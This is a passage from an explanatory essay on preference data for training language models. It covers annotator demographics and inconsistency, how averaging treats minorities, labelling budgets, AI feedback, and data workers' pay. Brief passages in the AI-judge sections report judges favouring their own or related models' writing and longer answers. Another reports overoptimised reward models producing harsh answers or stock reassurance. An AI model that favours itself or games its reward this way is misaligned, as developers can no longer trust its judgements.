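Ali and colleagues ran the more direct experiment, training models on different groups' feedback and comparing the results. They took equal numbers of ratings from women and men, from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants, and fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on each set. Because they used direct preference optimisation, the experiment can't show what a reward model would have learned. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the results.

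Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional awareness scores 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives' ratings, and training on white participants' ratings gave scores 4.6 points higher than training on Black participants'. All three differences were statistically significant, but each appeared only in the quality being rated. For example, the models trained on women's and men's toxicity ratings did not differ in emotional awareness. The differences are small compared with the effect of training itself. Fine-tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by about 24 points, roughly seven times the difference between the models trained on women's and men's ratings.

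The direction of these results makes sense if stricter raters give training more to correct. Men saw less toxicity in the answers, and training on their ratings removed less of it. Conservatives and Black participants already found the answers emotionally aware, and training on their ratings improved emotional awareness less. The results don't show that white liberals make better annotators. GPT-4o-mini judged every model by one standard of emotional awareness, which may be closer to some groups' standards than to others', even though human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time. The researchers would have to ask Black users to find out whether a model trained on Black participants' ratings serves them better.

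### Why some studies find little difference

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* is the main evidence that annotators' backgrounds make little difference. Its 550 raters chose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who is afraid of layoffs should admit this to the team. The researchers calculated how often each group chose the action that showed a given trait. Raters from England and the United States chose the empathetic action at the same rate (42%), and the assertive one at the same rate (49%). The largest gap between the two countries was four points, on regulating one's emotions. Women and men differed by at most two points on the traits for which the study reports figures for both. Age came closest to being an exception, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic action 47% of the time, against 41% or 42% in the older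 groups. The researchers describe the rates as consistent across groups.

This result doesn't contradict the studies that found differences. The dilemmas concerned composure, friendship and risk (one involved a flash sale on flights to Iceland), and people who disagree bitterly about racism may well give the same advice on these subjects. Nearly all the raters were from two English-speaking countries, and the study classified them by nationality, age and gender, whereas Sap and colleagues found the largest gaps between raters with different political and racial attitudes.

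Averaging may also hide differences between groups. Suppose 80% of younger raters and 20% of older raters choose the empathetic action in one dilemma, and the proportions are reversed in another. Both groups then average 50%, although they disagree sharply in both dilemmas. The average measures only a general leaning towards empathy, while a reward model learns from the individual choices.

The number of people who judge each item limits what a study can say about particular items:

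| Study | People | Material | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sap and colleagues, small set | 641 | 15 posts | 641 |
| Sap and colleagues, large set | 173 | 571 posts | 6 |
| Aroyo and colleagues, US sample | 104 | 350 conversations | 104 |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,095 | 1,761 answers | 3.1 on average |
| *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* | 550 | 2,262 dilemmas | 10 |

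With ten judgements on a dilemma, five from each of two groups, the standard error of the difference between the groups is about 32 percentage points when opinion is evenly split, so even a gap of 50 points could easily be due to chance. With 50 people in each group, the standard error falls to 10 points. A study with few judgements per item can still detect a general leaning by pooling thousands of items, but it can't identify the questions on which the groups disagree, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

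Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal with one another. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the other groups. A small sample from any group can therefore easily misrepresent it. Taken together, these studies suggest that demographic groups do differ on contested subjects, but that the differences are usually modest and much smaller than those between individuals.

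### Judgements that are not stable preferences

Some of the disagreement between individuals may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have worked hard to combine annotators' preferences without first checking that annotators have them. They draw on a long tradition of survey research. In 1964 Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related, as if many people had no opinion and had replied out of politeness. Others weigh real considerations but form their view on the spot, so it depends on the question's wording or on what is on their minds at the time.

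Some participants in PRISM unknowingly scored the same content more than once. One gave a chatbot's routine greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of nearly identical items, 20% received scores that differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning. On these, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Two versions of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems received average harm ratings of 80 and 65, and one person rated them 100 and 0.

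In their most quoted result, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether the request was harmful. Consistent annotators also rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. If both findings hold generally, a developer that treats all annotators alike is training on a more permissive standard than its consistent annotators would apply.

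The link between consistency and strictness may be partly a product of how the researchers measured inconsistency. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within one theme, such as privacy, by the variation in that person's ratings across randomly chosen prompts, rather than comparing repeated ratings of the same item. By this measure, someone who condemns everything on a theme looks more consistent than someone who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones.

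The filter was also severe, since splitting the annotators at the median removes half of them. The researchers then repeatedly drew five people from a group and took a majority vote. In an appendix, they report 17 prompts whose label changed when they drew only from the more consistent half and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts, in which case filtering out inconsistent annotators alone changed fewer labels. A changed label isn't necessarily a better one, and Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering would improve a reward model.

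They found that age, gender, ethnicity, politics, income and education explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency among 97 annotators, which helps to separate unstable judgements from demographic differences. A developer can't avoid unstable judgements by hiring from different demographic groups, and filtering for stability wouldn't obviously remove one group, though the sample is too small to exclude a modest effect.

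The direct test is to show people the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating a random 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between and preferably in a different session. For comparisons, the measure is how often the person makes the same choice. Swapping the order of the two answers on some repeats is sensible, because a person who always picks the answer on the left would otherwise look perfectly stable or unstable, depending on the layout.

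They also say that estimating one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At the recommended rates, that person must judge roughly 190 to 400 items. The median participant made 19 comparisons in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment, so datasets with many brief contributors can be used to measure how consistent the pool is, and how consistently it judges particular kinds of item, but not how consistent each person is. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for an annotator who makes the same choice 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way, too wide to justify dismissing anyone for a slightly low score.

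A developer can detect sensitivity to wording by writing two equivalent versions of 10% to 15% of the items and showing each version to different annotators. Allowing "unsure" as an answer helps identify questions on which people have no view. No consistency test will catch an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer meant "kind", because that person's preferences are stable. Only interviews or clearer instructions will reveal the misunderstanding.

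Unstable judgements also make groups look more alike than they are. If 90% of one group and 10% of another really favour an answer, but 30% of all judgements are coin tosses, the observed figures are 78% and 22%. A developer therefore needs the repeated items as well to measure how far two groups differ.

### What averaging does to a minority

Suppose that 100 annotators compare answers X and Y to the same prompt. Seventy belong to a group in which 90% favour X, and thirty to a group in which 90% favour Y. Then 66 annotators choose X, 63 from the larger group and 3 from the smaller one. A reward model that learns this share exactly scores X higher than Y by $\ln(66/34)$, or about 0.66. An answer's score doesn't depend on who is asking, so X ranks above Y for everyone.

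Reinforcement learning then widens the majority's lead. If the starting model is equally likely to give X or Y, and training reaches the best balance between reward and KL penalty, the trained model's odds of giving X are $e^{0.66/\beta}$ to 1. With $\beta$ at 0.2, as in the earlier illustration of the penalty, the odds are about 28 to 1, so the model gives X more than 96% of the time. It would give X in 66% of cases, like the annotators, only if $\beta$ were 1. If the model always gives X, 90% of the larger group get the answer they prefer, compared with 10% of the smaller group. Using a separate model for each group would raise the number of people who get the answer they prefer from 66 to 90 out of 100, and the additional 24 would all be in the smaller group.

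Deployed models seem to give less varied answers than people, although RLHF may not be the only cause. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, a model sampled 20 times recommended the same action more than 90% of the time on average for dilemmas that divided people almost evenly. Ten models from different families agreed at least 83% of the time, so a user who dislikes one assistant's advice will probably get the same advice from another.

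The 66% could also have arisen without any groups, if each of the 100 people has only a weak leaning towards X and chooses it 66% of the time. A reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons learns the same gap of 0.66 in both situations. Ordinary annotator agreement doesn't distinguish them either, because two people chosen at random agree 55% of the time in both. Showing people the same comparison twice does distinguish them. People repeat their own choice 82% of the time if there are two groups whose members make their group's usual choice 90% of the time, but only 55% of the time if everyone has the same weak leaning. In that second case, separate models would satisfy nobody any better.

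### Ways of combining judgements

Every remedy starts with having several annotators judge each item, but the benefit depends on how the developer uses their votes. Keeping only the majority's choice makes the annotators look more unanimous than they were. If three annotators from the example judge each copy of the comparison, X wins the majority vote 73% of the time, and with five it wins 78% of the time.

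Ali and colleagues compared ways of handling disagreement between raters when training models to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 percentage points, averaging the ratings by 23, taking the majority's rating by 16, and using only answers on which all raters agreed by 4. Part of the difference comes from the amount of data, since raters disagreed about some 85% of the answers and requiring unanimity discards those. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though it leaves a single label for each answer, as a majority vote does. This suggests that the strength of the minority's view is information worth keeping. Reducing the five-point rating scale to two points also made the training less effective, lowering toxicity by 20 percentage points instead of 24. The experiment measured only toxicity, so it doesn't show whether any of these methods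 treats a minority more fairly.

Quotas set the proportions of the groups in the workforce. If the minority in the example makes up 30% of users but only 10% of annotators, 82% of the votes go to X. A quota corrects this to 66%, which is worth doing, but X still wins. The number of groups to fill also grows quickly as traits are added. Aroyo and colleagues sought equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Adding two genders and three political positions would make 72 combinations, and ten people in each would mean recruiting 720. A workforce balanced only by ethnicity may also miss the more important divisions, since beliefs predicted ratings better than race did in Sap and colleagues' study. Their study of 571 posts used a single question for each attitude, which is easy to add to any recruitment form.

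Group weights change how much each person's judgements count in the reward model's loss. In the example, X and Y tie if each minority judgement counts $7/3$ times as much as a majority judgement. With any greater weight, Y wins, and the single model disappoints most of the 70 instead of most of the 30. Weighting can therefore change which group is disappointed, but it doesn't reduce the conflict between them. It also can't make up for people the developer never hired. If a group supplied 5 of 100 judgements and the developer gave it half the total weight, the data would be only about as informative as 19 equally weighted judgements.

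Whether weighting is legitimate depends on the annotators' role. Coyne thinks weighting has little place when annotators stand in for the designers, because their disagreement is then mostly noise, which a majority vote removes. When they provide evidence of a community's standards, he favours keeping the percentage, because the developer wants to know how opinion is spread. When they have authority to decide, he notes that majority rule is the usual starting point and gives even the losers some reason to accept the result, particularly if they can expect to win on other questions. In RLHF, if the same 30 people lose on every question about religion or family life, the argument for the majority's right to decide is much weaker.

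Some reward models could keep the disagreement instead of compressing it into one score. They might predict what share of people would choose a given answer, or what each annotator would choose. Aroyo and colleagues cite work by Davani and others that modelled raters individually within one shared network and improved the detection of hate speech. Unlike a single score, such predictions can distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from a strong one that a minority strongly opposes. But the language model must still give some answer. It could set out both views, ask the user what kind of reply would help, or vary its answers in proportion to public opinion. Varying them would mean that two people with the same problem get opposite advice by chance, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* doesn't recommend it, although it uses public opinion as its yardstick.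 Setting out both views seems better when the user hasn't asked for a single recommendation.

Separate models for different users offer the largest gain in the example, but only if the developer knows which user wants which model. If it assigns 70% of people to the right group, 90% of those people and 10% of the rest get the answer they prefer. That is 66% of all users, the same as with the single model. Below that accuracy, separate models do worse overall. People vary so much within every demographic group that guesses based on age, ethnicity or nationality could easily be less accurate than that. Letting users state what they want is more promising. Learning each person's preferences from their choices would take more comparisons than most users will ever make, and would work only if those preferences were stable.

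Personalisation also suits only some kinds of disagreement. A model can give a grieving user the religious reply they want without affecting anyone else. But when it describes a racist post to a user who doesn't regard the post as racist, the people the post insults also have an interest in the description.

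## What human feedback costs and when AI judgements can replace it

Developers can make the data more informative by collecting several judgements on each item, repeating some of them and recruiting annotators from more groups, but each of these costs money. A developer can estimate the total cost fairly well from a few quantities, and can use the same estimate to work out how much it could save by having a model do some of the judging.

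### Drawing up a budget

The price of a set of comparisons is roughly

$$C = \frac{N \, L \, (t/60) \, w \, (1+q)}{1-m}$$

Here $N$ is the number of comparisons, $L$ the number of labels (separate annotators' judgements) for each, $t$ the minutes per label and $w$ the hourly rate. Checking adds a fraction $q$ to the work, and $m$ is the vendor's gross margin, the share of the price left after the vendor pays the annotators.

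Suppose a developer wants 50,000 comparisons, and an annotator earning $20 an hour needs 5 minutes for each. That is 4,167 hours of work, or about 17 people working full-time for six weeks, and it costs about $83,000, or $1.67 per label. Three labels for each comparison cost $250,000. One label each from experts at $100 an hour costs $417,000. If checking adds a tenth to the work and the vendor keeps a third of the price, the totals rise by 65%:

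| Plan for 50,000 comparisons | Labelling | With checking | With the vendor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, $20 an hour | $83,000 | $92,000 | $138,000 |
| Three labels, $20 an hour | $250,000 | $275,000 | $413,000 |
| One expert label, $100 an hour | $417,000 | $458,000 | $688,000 |

A margin of a third is realistic for at least one large vendor, Mercor, which recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to produce training data. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which relays a report by The Information on a financial document.

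The hourly rate is much harder to guess. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily summary of advertised pay, covered 3,988 open roles on December 4, 2026. For roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the median rate was $300 an hour on the best-paying platform and $24 on the worst-paying one. At those rates, the 4,167 hours would cost $1.25 million or $100,000. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertisements offering attorneys $400 an hour. Advertisements are meant to attract applicants and don't show what people end up earning or how many hours they get. The developer also pays the vendor's margin. A developer can get a better estimate by asking several vendors for quotes and timing a few hundred items in a pilot, since a lawyer comparing two long contracts will need far more than 5 minutes.

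Some of the data will also be unusable. Lambert describes a small contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers data weekly for six weeks. The buyer and the vendor spend the first weeks correcting misunderstandings, so the buyer should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. At the prices in the table, $500,000 buys about 182,000 general labels or 36,000 expert ones. If a fifth are unusable, each remaining label costs 25% more.

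Comparisons also go out of date. They are most useful when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, because each model writes differently. If a developer buys all the data before the training software is ready, the data may cover the mistakes of a model nobody uses any more. Meta trained Llama 2 on human preferences collected in 14 stages. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model, and he recommends collecting data continually. He also warns that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal action, and that standard contracts often forbid publishing the data.

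### Single labels and rankings

Ouyang and colleagues bought only one label for most comparisons, and there is a good statistical argument for doing so. If an annotator finds the better answer 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, one label supplies about 0.37 bits of information, where 1 bit would settle completely which of two answers is better. Three labels on the same comparison supply 0.71 bits together, because the second and third mostly confirm the first. Three labels on three different comparisons supply 1.10 bits, about 55% more for the same money.

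However, a single label per comparison can't show where annotators disagree. A sensible compromise is to buy one label for most comparisons and three for a random tenth. For 50,000 comparisons, this takes 60,000 labels and raises the labelling cost from $83,000 to $100,000, but it lets the developer measure disagreement on 5,000 comparisons.

OpenAI saved more labour by asking annotators for rankings. Pairing each of $K$ answers with the $K-1$ others counts every pair twice, so there are $K(K-1)/2$ distinct pairs. With nine answers, an annotator would read 72 answers to judge all 36 pairs separately, but only nine to rank them.

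The 36 comparisons provide much less information than 36 independent ones. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so that comparison adds nothing. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, fewer than the possible outcomes of 19 yes-or-no choices, so the ranking can't contain more information than 19 independent comparisons. The errors are also connected, because if the annotator overlooks a false statement in one answer, up to eight comparisons may be wrong.

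When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, these correlations made the reward model overfit (it memorised its examples and predicted new ones worse) after a single pass. This happened because each answer appeared in up to eight separate training updates. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together, which also took less computation because the reward model had to process each answer only once.

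OpenAI's 33,000 prompts could have yielded from 198,000 comparisons, if every ranking had four answers, to nearly 1.2 million, if every ranking had nine. Ouyang and colleagues don't give the cost. If a ranking took 10 minutes at $20 an hour, the labelling would have cost about $110,000. Anyone comparing datasets or vendors' offers should therefore ask how many separate rankings people made.

Datasets have varied widely in size. Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarising models on nearly 65,000 comparisons, which would cost about $108,000 at $1.67 each. At the same rate, the roughly 1.4 million comparisons Meta collected for Llama 2 (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) would cost about $2.4 million. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for models. HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) has about 40,000 comparisons, far fewer than Meta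 collected privately two years earlier.

### Data and computing costs

InstructGPT's human data and computing cost little compared with the original training of GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues measure computing in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a quadrillion operations a second for a day. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and RLHF took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3.

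If a graphics processor of the time performed 30 trillion useful operations a second and cost $1.50 an hour, a petaflop/s-day would have cost $1,200. At that rate, the two fine-tuning steps would have cost about $78,000 and GPT-3 about $4.4 million. The final fine-tuning runs would therefore have cost about as much as the rankings. Experiments and failed runs would add to the computing bill, and researchers' salaries would add to the cost of both the computing and the rankings.

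Post-training, the training done after the base model is built, has since grown much larger. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models, from o1 to the GPT-5 series, to post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning on the same base model. Much of that training used automatic checks, so spending on human preferences may not have grown as fast.

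Company accounts allow a rough comparison of spending on human data and computing. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The investment research site Sacra gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, as 茄子 reports, and about 91% of it came from developers of AI models. Together, those developers therefore paid Mercor about one-sixteenth of what Anthropic alone spent on computing. Mercor has large competitors, and Anthropic's figure includes the cost of answering customers' requests, so this is not the ratio of data to training costs at any company.

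### What laboratories spend on human data

The most quoted estimate is that each leading laboratory spends about $1 billion a year on human data. In a recruiting company's blog post, *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, Lu (2025) attributes the figure to a Time magazine investigation. If the estimate holds for Anthropic, human data costs the company about a sixth as much as computing at its 2025 rate of computing spending, and about 4% as much at its 2026 rate.

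Vendors' revenues make an estimate of billions of dollars a year for the industry plausible, but they don't confirm it. 虎嗅's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, cites Forbes for revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024 at Surge AI, another American vendor. Mercor earned less than $614 million in 2025. These sums cover example answers, grading criteria and simulated workplaces as well as comparisons, and no public figure separates them.

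Estimates for China are equally hard to reconcile. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Huxiu (虎嗅) puts the core Chinese budget for advanced data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million. One figure may include routine labelling that the other leaves out.

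Mercor's figures are consistent with one another. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a syndicated New York Times article, reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Its revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, and about two-thirds of revenue goes to contractors, or $3.7 million a day. But both figures probably come from Mercor, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Mercor's chief executive announced its $20 billion valuation in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), but that valuation reflects what investors expect the company to earn and is weak evidence of present demand.

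### From comparisons to grading criteria

A growing share of the money goes to professionals who write down what counts as good work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote possible user requests, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria that the answer should meet. Each task took hours. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for criteria like these.

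Written criteria are expensive to produce but cheap to reuse, because a model can apply them to every answer that the language model in training gives to the same request. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours writing one set at $100 an hour. The same $400 would buy 48 five-minute comparisons, each covering only two answers. If the criteria are used to grade 160 answers, the lawyer's work costs $2.50 per answer. However, the criteria fit only one request, whereas a reward model trained on comparisons can score answers to requests that no annotator has seen.

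Buyers in China now pay per item for even more elaborate material. 虎嗅's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a record of how a real user behaved, and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. Such prices attract fraud. In one case the article describes, an order worth 5 million yuan passed through a chain of middlemen, and the people at the end received 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Suppliers carefully labelled the first 5% of the data and padded the rest.

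A buyer who inspects only the first delivery will miss this, so it is better to check random items from every batch and to forbid subcontracting without permission. Chinese laboratories have also begun to train models with and without a supplier's data, and they blacklist suppliers whose data makes no difference. A developer can test comparison data cheaply by training two reward models, one with the new batch and one without, and evaluating both on trusted comparisons that were not used to train either.

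### How AI feedback works

Many new projects avoid these costs by buying no human comparisons. Lambert lists AI feedback and ready-made reward models among the usual substitutes. Some companies also ask their users to choose between two answers or to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This costs almost nothing per judgement, but the companies learn little about why the user clicked.

In the simplest form of AI feedback, a developer gives a judge model the prompt, two answers and an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer". The judge replies A or B, and the developer reads the probability of each letter. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the developer rescales them to 0.75 and 0.25. The developer then repeats the process with the answers swapped and averages each answer's two scores to cancel out any preference for the answer that comes first.

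The reward model can learn from the probability itself, which says more than a bare choice. If the judge gives answer A a probability $p$ of being better, and $\Delta$ is A's reward minus B's, the loss is

$$L = -p \ln \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \ln \sigma(-\Delta)$$

The loss is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. For $p = 0.75$, the best difference in reward is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If the judge is certain, $p$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the loss used for human comparisons. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

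Anthropic made the method well known with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used it to make a model less harmful. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and used it at two points:

- A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harm. It then criticised its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random and rewrote it, several times over. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers.
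- The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each such prompt, and a judge model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

The reward model learned from about 135,000 comparisons on helpfulness, which people still judged, and 183,000 machine-made ones on harmlessness. Having people make the harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $305,000, at $1.67 each. The principles also let outsiders read the designers' standard, although the judge has to interpret it. Too much training against this reward model produced answers that were overly harsh or ended in stock phrases of reassurance. Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure when they optimised too hard against human data.

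In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on human comparisons and another on the judgements of PaLM 2, a large Google model. People preferred the human-feedback model's summaries to those of a supervised model 73% of the time, and the AI-feedback model's 71% of the time. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they preferred each equally often. The researchers estimated that a judgement cost 6 cents from a model and 67 cents from a person.

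Those were short summaries, which people and models judge by much the same criteria. The judge was also much larger than the model being trained, so part of the benefit may have come from its greater knowledge. The result shows that AI feedback can match feedback from ordinary annotators on a simple task, but not whether it would do so if the judge had no more knowledge than the model it was judging.

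### How closely AI judges match people

The usual measure of an AI judge is how often it agrees with human annotators. This can understate the judge's accuracy, because annotators often disagree with one another. If an annotator finds the better answer 84% of the time, even a perfect judge would agree with that annotator only 84% of the time. In Lee and colleagues' study, the judge chose the same summary as the annotators about 78% of the time. If those annotators were right 84% of the time and the judge's errors were unrelated to theirs, the judge was right about 91% of the time.

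When a reward model learns from forty annotators, many of their mistakes average out because they differ from person to person. A single AI judge repeats the same kinds of mistakes across all 50,000 comparisons. If it picks the longer answer in uncertain cases, the reward model learns to reward length, and reinforcement learning produces long answers. Two sources of feedback with the same agreement rate can therefore have very different effects on the finished model.

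Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured several of these habits in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, slightly more than people agreed with one another (81%). But when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, it gave the same verdict in only about 65% of cases. Other judges of the time could wrongly prefer an answer that repeated its own points in different words. Larger judges are less affected by order. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the smallest judge favoured one position regardless of content on 56% of items, and the largest on 18%.

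AI judges may also favour their own writing and that of related models. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that the better a model could recognise its own writing, the more it preferred that writing. Li and colleagues found in *Preference Leakage* (2025) that judges also favoured models trained on the judge's output or on a related model's. Developers now train many models on machine-written text, so a judge related to the model that wrote that text is a poor choice for comparing them.

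Human annotators have similar faults, and an AI judge trained on human preferences may have inherited some of them. Lambert lists preferences for length, certain formats, strong openings and answers that flatter the reader's opinions. A fair comparison is between the judge and the annotators a developer could actually hire, who often didn't click links to check that they worked.

AI judges are least reliable on questions they can't answer correctly themselves. In *JudgeBench* (2024), Tan and colleagues paired correct and incorrect answers to hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge. GPT-4o picked the correct answer little more often than chance, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, picked it about 75% of the time. Models have since become far better at such questions, so a 2026 judge would surely catch more of the errors. But the problem remains when the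 model being trained is working on tasks at the limit of the judge's ability.

People can help AI judges by writing correct answers for them to refer to, without judging every response themselves. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found in *No Free Labels* (2025) that AI judges agreed with experts much less on questions the judges couldn't answer correctly. Giving the judges a correct answer written by a person closed much of that gap, and a small judge with good reference answers could do better than a large one using its own answers.

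Written criteria have a similar effect. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), 262 physicians helped write more than 48,000 criteria for grading answers in 5,000 health conversations. A model judging whether answers met these criteria matched physicians' decisions better than the average physician did in five of seven subject areas. The model only had to check narrow points that physicians had already decided were important, such as whether an answer advised calling an ambulance.

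Greater knowledge doesn't necessarily make an AI a better judge of questions of taste and values. If its judgements were as firm as the advice that models gave in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, its labels would be nearly unanimous on questions that split people evenly, and the reward model trained on those labels would not reflect the disagreement.

### Dividing the work between people and models

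A reasonable rule is to use programs for whatever they can check, models to judge qualities that people have already defined, and human feedback for everything else, including how well the models judge.

Programs are the cheapest way to judge answers when the task determines which answer is better. Lambert's example is a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence begins with "g". The developer generates one poem with that condition and one without it, and knows which should be rated higher before anyone reads them. But somebody has to write the check correctly. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and 虎嗅 reports that 59.4% of the 138 tasks examined had substantial problems.

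A model judge should agree with annotators about as often as they agree with one another on the same items. If two annotators agree 73% of the time and the judge agrees with each of them about as often, replacing some annotators with the judge probably loses little, provided the disagreements aren't concentrated in long answers, one language or one subject. A random sample of 2,000 comparisons measures the overall agreement rate to within about 2 percentage points. For a subject with only 100 comparisons in the sample, the margin is about 9 points, so important subjects need larger, separate samples.

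Whether this test applies depends on which of Coyne's three roles the annotators have. If they stand in for the designers, a model that applies the designers' criteria equally well can replace them. If they supply knowledge, a model can replace them only where it has that knowledge. If they have authority to decide for the public, a model can't replace them, however accurately it predicts their votes, because predicting people's votes doesn't give them a say in the decision.

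AI judging saves a lot of money even when people check many of the comparisons. Suppose an AI judge reads 3,000 tokens per comparison and writes 500, at $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. Judging 50,000 comparisons in both orders costs $1,650. If the verdict changes with the order in 15% of cases, people can judge those 7,500 comparisons and the random 2,000 for about $16,000. The total is under $18,000, compared with $83,000 if people label everything. The developer could spend the difference on experts for the hardest items, or on collecting several labels for items where people are likely to disagree.

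Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such a division in *Hybrid Preferences*. They collected both human and model labels for 10,000 comparisons and trained a system to predict which ones were worth sending to people. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, reward models trained on the resulting mixture scored 7 to 13 percentage points higher than those trained on labels from only one source. Human labels helped most with prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. The researchers had used RewardBench scores to learn which mixtures worked, which inflates the result, but the method also helped on preference datasets it had not been fitted to. The best division for a 2024 judge will probably send too many items to people now, so a developer should repeat the test with each new judge.

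## Pay and working conditions of annotators

The price a developer pays for a comparison doesn't show how much of it reaches the annotator or how many unpaid hours the job took. Developers publish almost nothing on the subject, so most of the evidence comes from journalists, a trade union and workers' legal complaints. Much of this evidence is about other kinds of data work, which the same companies sell and the same people often do.

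### From the laboratory to the annotator

AI laboratories usually buy annotation from data companies instead of employing annotators themselves. *The Exploitation of Data Workers*, published by the investor coalition ICCR, distinguishes outsourcing firms, which run offices with managers, from online platforms, where people take tasks individually. Scale AI, an American data company, runs an online platform called Outlier with more than 900,000 freelancers. Its customers include Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, a 2026 statement by the European privacy group noyb.

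GlobalLogic, which supplies Google with people to rate AI answers, employs some of them directly and gets others through at least seven staffing firms. Two people doing the same job can therefore have different employers and benefits. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, suggests that GlobalLogic may use several staffing firms to make them bid against one another.

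Annotators often don't know whose model they are training. Katya, a pseudonym, wrote requests and grading criteria for Mercor on the project that 凤凰网 describes. Her managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't say what the data was for. Laboratories have commercial reasons for this secrecy, because a data company may serve several rivals and its projects reveal what each laboratory wants to improve. Meta even owns 49% of Scale, according to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises. But because of the secrecy, annotators can't complain to the customer or ask it what a vague instruction means, which is a particular problem if they are supposed to judge as the model's designers would.

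Buyers are best placed to improve annotators' working conditions. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), a study of people who buy work on task platforms, points out that both platforms and workers depend on buyers for their income, while earlier research found platforms resistant to change.

### The Kenyan workers who labelled text for OpenAI

The best-known case involved labelling text for a safety classifier. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME magazine that OpenAI began sending passages of text to the outsourcing firm Sama in November 2021. About three dozen people in Kenya labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to build a filter for ChatGPT and to help remove such text from training data. A different group, the roughly 40 contractors described earlier, compared answers for InstructGPT,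 so the Kenyan wages are not evidence of what OpenAI paid for comparisons.

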